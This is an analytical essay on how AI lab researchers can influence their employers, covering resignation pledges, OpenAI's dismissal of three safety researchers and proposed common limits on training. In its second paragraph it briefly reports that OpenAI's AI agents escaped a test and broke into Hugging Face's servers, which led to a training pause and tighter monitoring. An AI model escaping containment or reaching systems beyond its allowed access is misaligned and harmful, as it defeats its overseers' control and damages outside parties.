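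Cancelling the donation also cost OpenAI little compared with losing a star researcher. If her departure would cost the company $100 million, a one-in-four chance of losing her would have an expected cost of $25 million, as much as the whole donation. Managers could therefore have reason to cancel it even if they thought a resignation was unlikely. Nobody has reported that a researcher threatened to leave over the donation, so open criticism may have been enough.

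In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August it announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. The company also isolated its test systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

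The incident is the most likely cause of these measures because they match it so closely. Nolan thinks OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly because of the growing concern that had also produced the July letter, so public pressure from staff may have contributed. Coxon resigned three weeks after the announcement, so his departure can't have caused it. The pause was limited. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

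Labs delayed or shelved other models in the autumn. Managers have their own reasons to hold back a model that has failed its safety tests, whatever their staff think. If researchers' objections led managers to hold back a model that had passed every test, that would be much better evidence of employees' power.

**Calls for common rules.** Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its most prominent advocates of restraint, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to document the safety of any large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Pachocki is both a leading researcher and an executive, so he can change policy without threatening to leave. When researchers hold such posts, it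 is hard to tell whether staff are influencing the leadership or are part of it.

The timing also suggests that scarcity isn't enough to give researchers influence. Labs were already paying the best researchers very large sums in 2025, but many of the changes at OpenAI came after the incidents and the political backlash of 2026. The incidents gave researchers a specific complaint and executives a reason to agree. Scarcity probably helped persuade executives to listen to them.

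### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on Thursday 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). Curi dated the dismissals to the same day. Some later reports give the date as 9 October because OpenAI publicly defended its decision that Friday, after the researchers published a letter about it.

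OpenAI said its investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It didn't publicly identify the information involved.

The researchers disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety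 above its near-term corporate interests.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a model safer. An employer can also enforce such a rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it.

Whatever the reason, OpenAI was prepared to lose three safety researchers when elite researchers were supposed to have enormous leverage. Even a lab that fears losing the researchers who make its models more capable may not fear losing those who check them. The three also warned that OpenAI's internal and public statements about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If so, the dismissals have weakened employees' voice at OpenAI, which matters more when they can't escape the race by moving to another lab.

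The dismissals may also discourage cooperation between labs. Researchers who want common safety standards have to talk to their counterparts at other labs, and they can't always tell which details their employer will consider secret.

### How a pledge to resign together could work

Employees of several labs could pledge to resign together unless all of those labs adopted a particular policy. Their threat wouldn't depend on having a more acceptable rival to work for, so it could still be effective if the labs' policies were the same. The nearest precedent is the letter that nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023, but those employees had an offer from Microsoft, while people protesting against the whole race would have to be ready to stop working for any company in it.

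A conditional pledge makes it safer to join a group resignation because it binds nobody until enough people have signed. In the earlier example, 17 objectors stayed after both labs had signed military contracts. They could pledge to resign only if at least 13 of them sign, which is just enough to cost the lab more than its contract is worth. A researcher who signs risks little if only five others do, because all six keep their jobs.

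Even after the thirteenth researcher signs, the managers may refuse to cancel the contract. Each researcher then gets a payoff of 1 by keeping her word and leaving the field, and 3 by breaking it and staying. Managers can work this out, so they can safely ignore the pledge unless breaking it would lower each signatory's payoff by more than 2. A signatory might create that penalty by handing over a deposit that she loses if she stays, or by signing publicly in a profession where people despise those who back down.

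A fund could also make leaving worth more than staying. It would have to offer much more than a modest stipend, but if managers believed it would pay, they would give way and it would never have to. Covering 100 researchers who would each give up $1 million a year for three years would take $300 million, only about 0.1% of the value of the shares that Anthropic's employees reportedly held when it listed.

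A pledge covering several labs can also benefit the labs themselves. In the example where two labs either test carefully or rush, rushing is worth 1 more to each, whatever the other does. Suppose employees at one lab credibly threaten it with a loss of 2 if it rushes. It slows down and gets 0, while its rival keeps rushing and gets 4. If employees at both labs make the same threat, both slow down and get 3 each, up from 1 when both were rushing. The threat at each lab has to be just as large as when only one lab faces it, but because both labs gain, some managers might quietly welcome a joint pledge.

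The labs could still undermine a pledge by offering large bonuses to the signatories they most needed, as Turner feared Google would do. If all 17 researchers in the example sign and the pledge takes effect at 13, it still holds after four people accept such offers, whereas a pledge that needs all 17 fails as soon as one does. Managers could also dismiss the organisers early, so it would help if an outsider kept the names secret until enough people had signed. Even a thousand signatories might not worry a real lab's managers if none of them directed its most important work.

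Everyone involved would also have to agree on what counts as a concession. "Slow down" is too vague, because a lab can postpone one model while training another, as OpenAI did in August. A workable demand would name an action that employees or outside inspectors could observe, such as waiting for a named evaluator's report before starting a training run above a certain size. This is harder at labs that keep their most sensitive findings within a small group, because most signatories would have to rely on others to know whether their employer had complied.

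The July letter met few of these conditions. People at competing labs signed it, but signing a call for better tools doesn't commit anyone to resign if governments or employers ignore it. The letter can still influence legislators, who may care more about how many experts are worried than about whether those experts would quit. A pledge to resign could backfire with legislators if it looked like highly paid employees were trying to dictate public policy.

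### Common limits agreed by the labs

By late 2026 some lab leaders were proposing joint restraint themselves. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that in October Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals for slowing development that the industry had discussed, and predicted that it would be hard to get all the leading labs to agree. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for labs to act collectively and for governments to change the labs' incentives. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

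About a week earlier, Pachocki had suggested a more specific method. Labs would agree on limits that none would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better).

Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that comparing perplexity across labs is harder than it sounds. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 700. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70 per token, and one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.56. If the limit were 0.68, the second lab would have to stop while the first could continue, although their models were equally good. Dividing the error by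 the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. Pachocki had also proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity, but each lab would have a reason to argue for the ones that favored it.

An agreement between labs would need some way to catch and punish violations, and employees could help with both. Staff are often the first to know when their own lab has broken a rule, and they could credibly threaten to leave as long as the other labs were hiring and keeping to the agreed limit.
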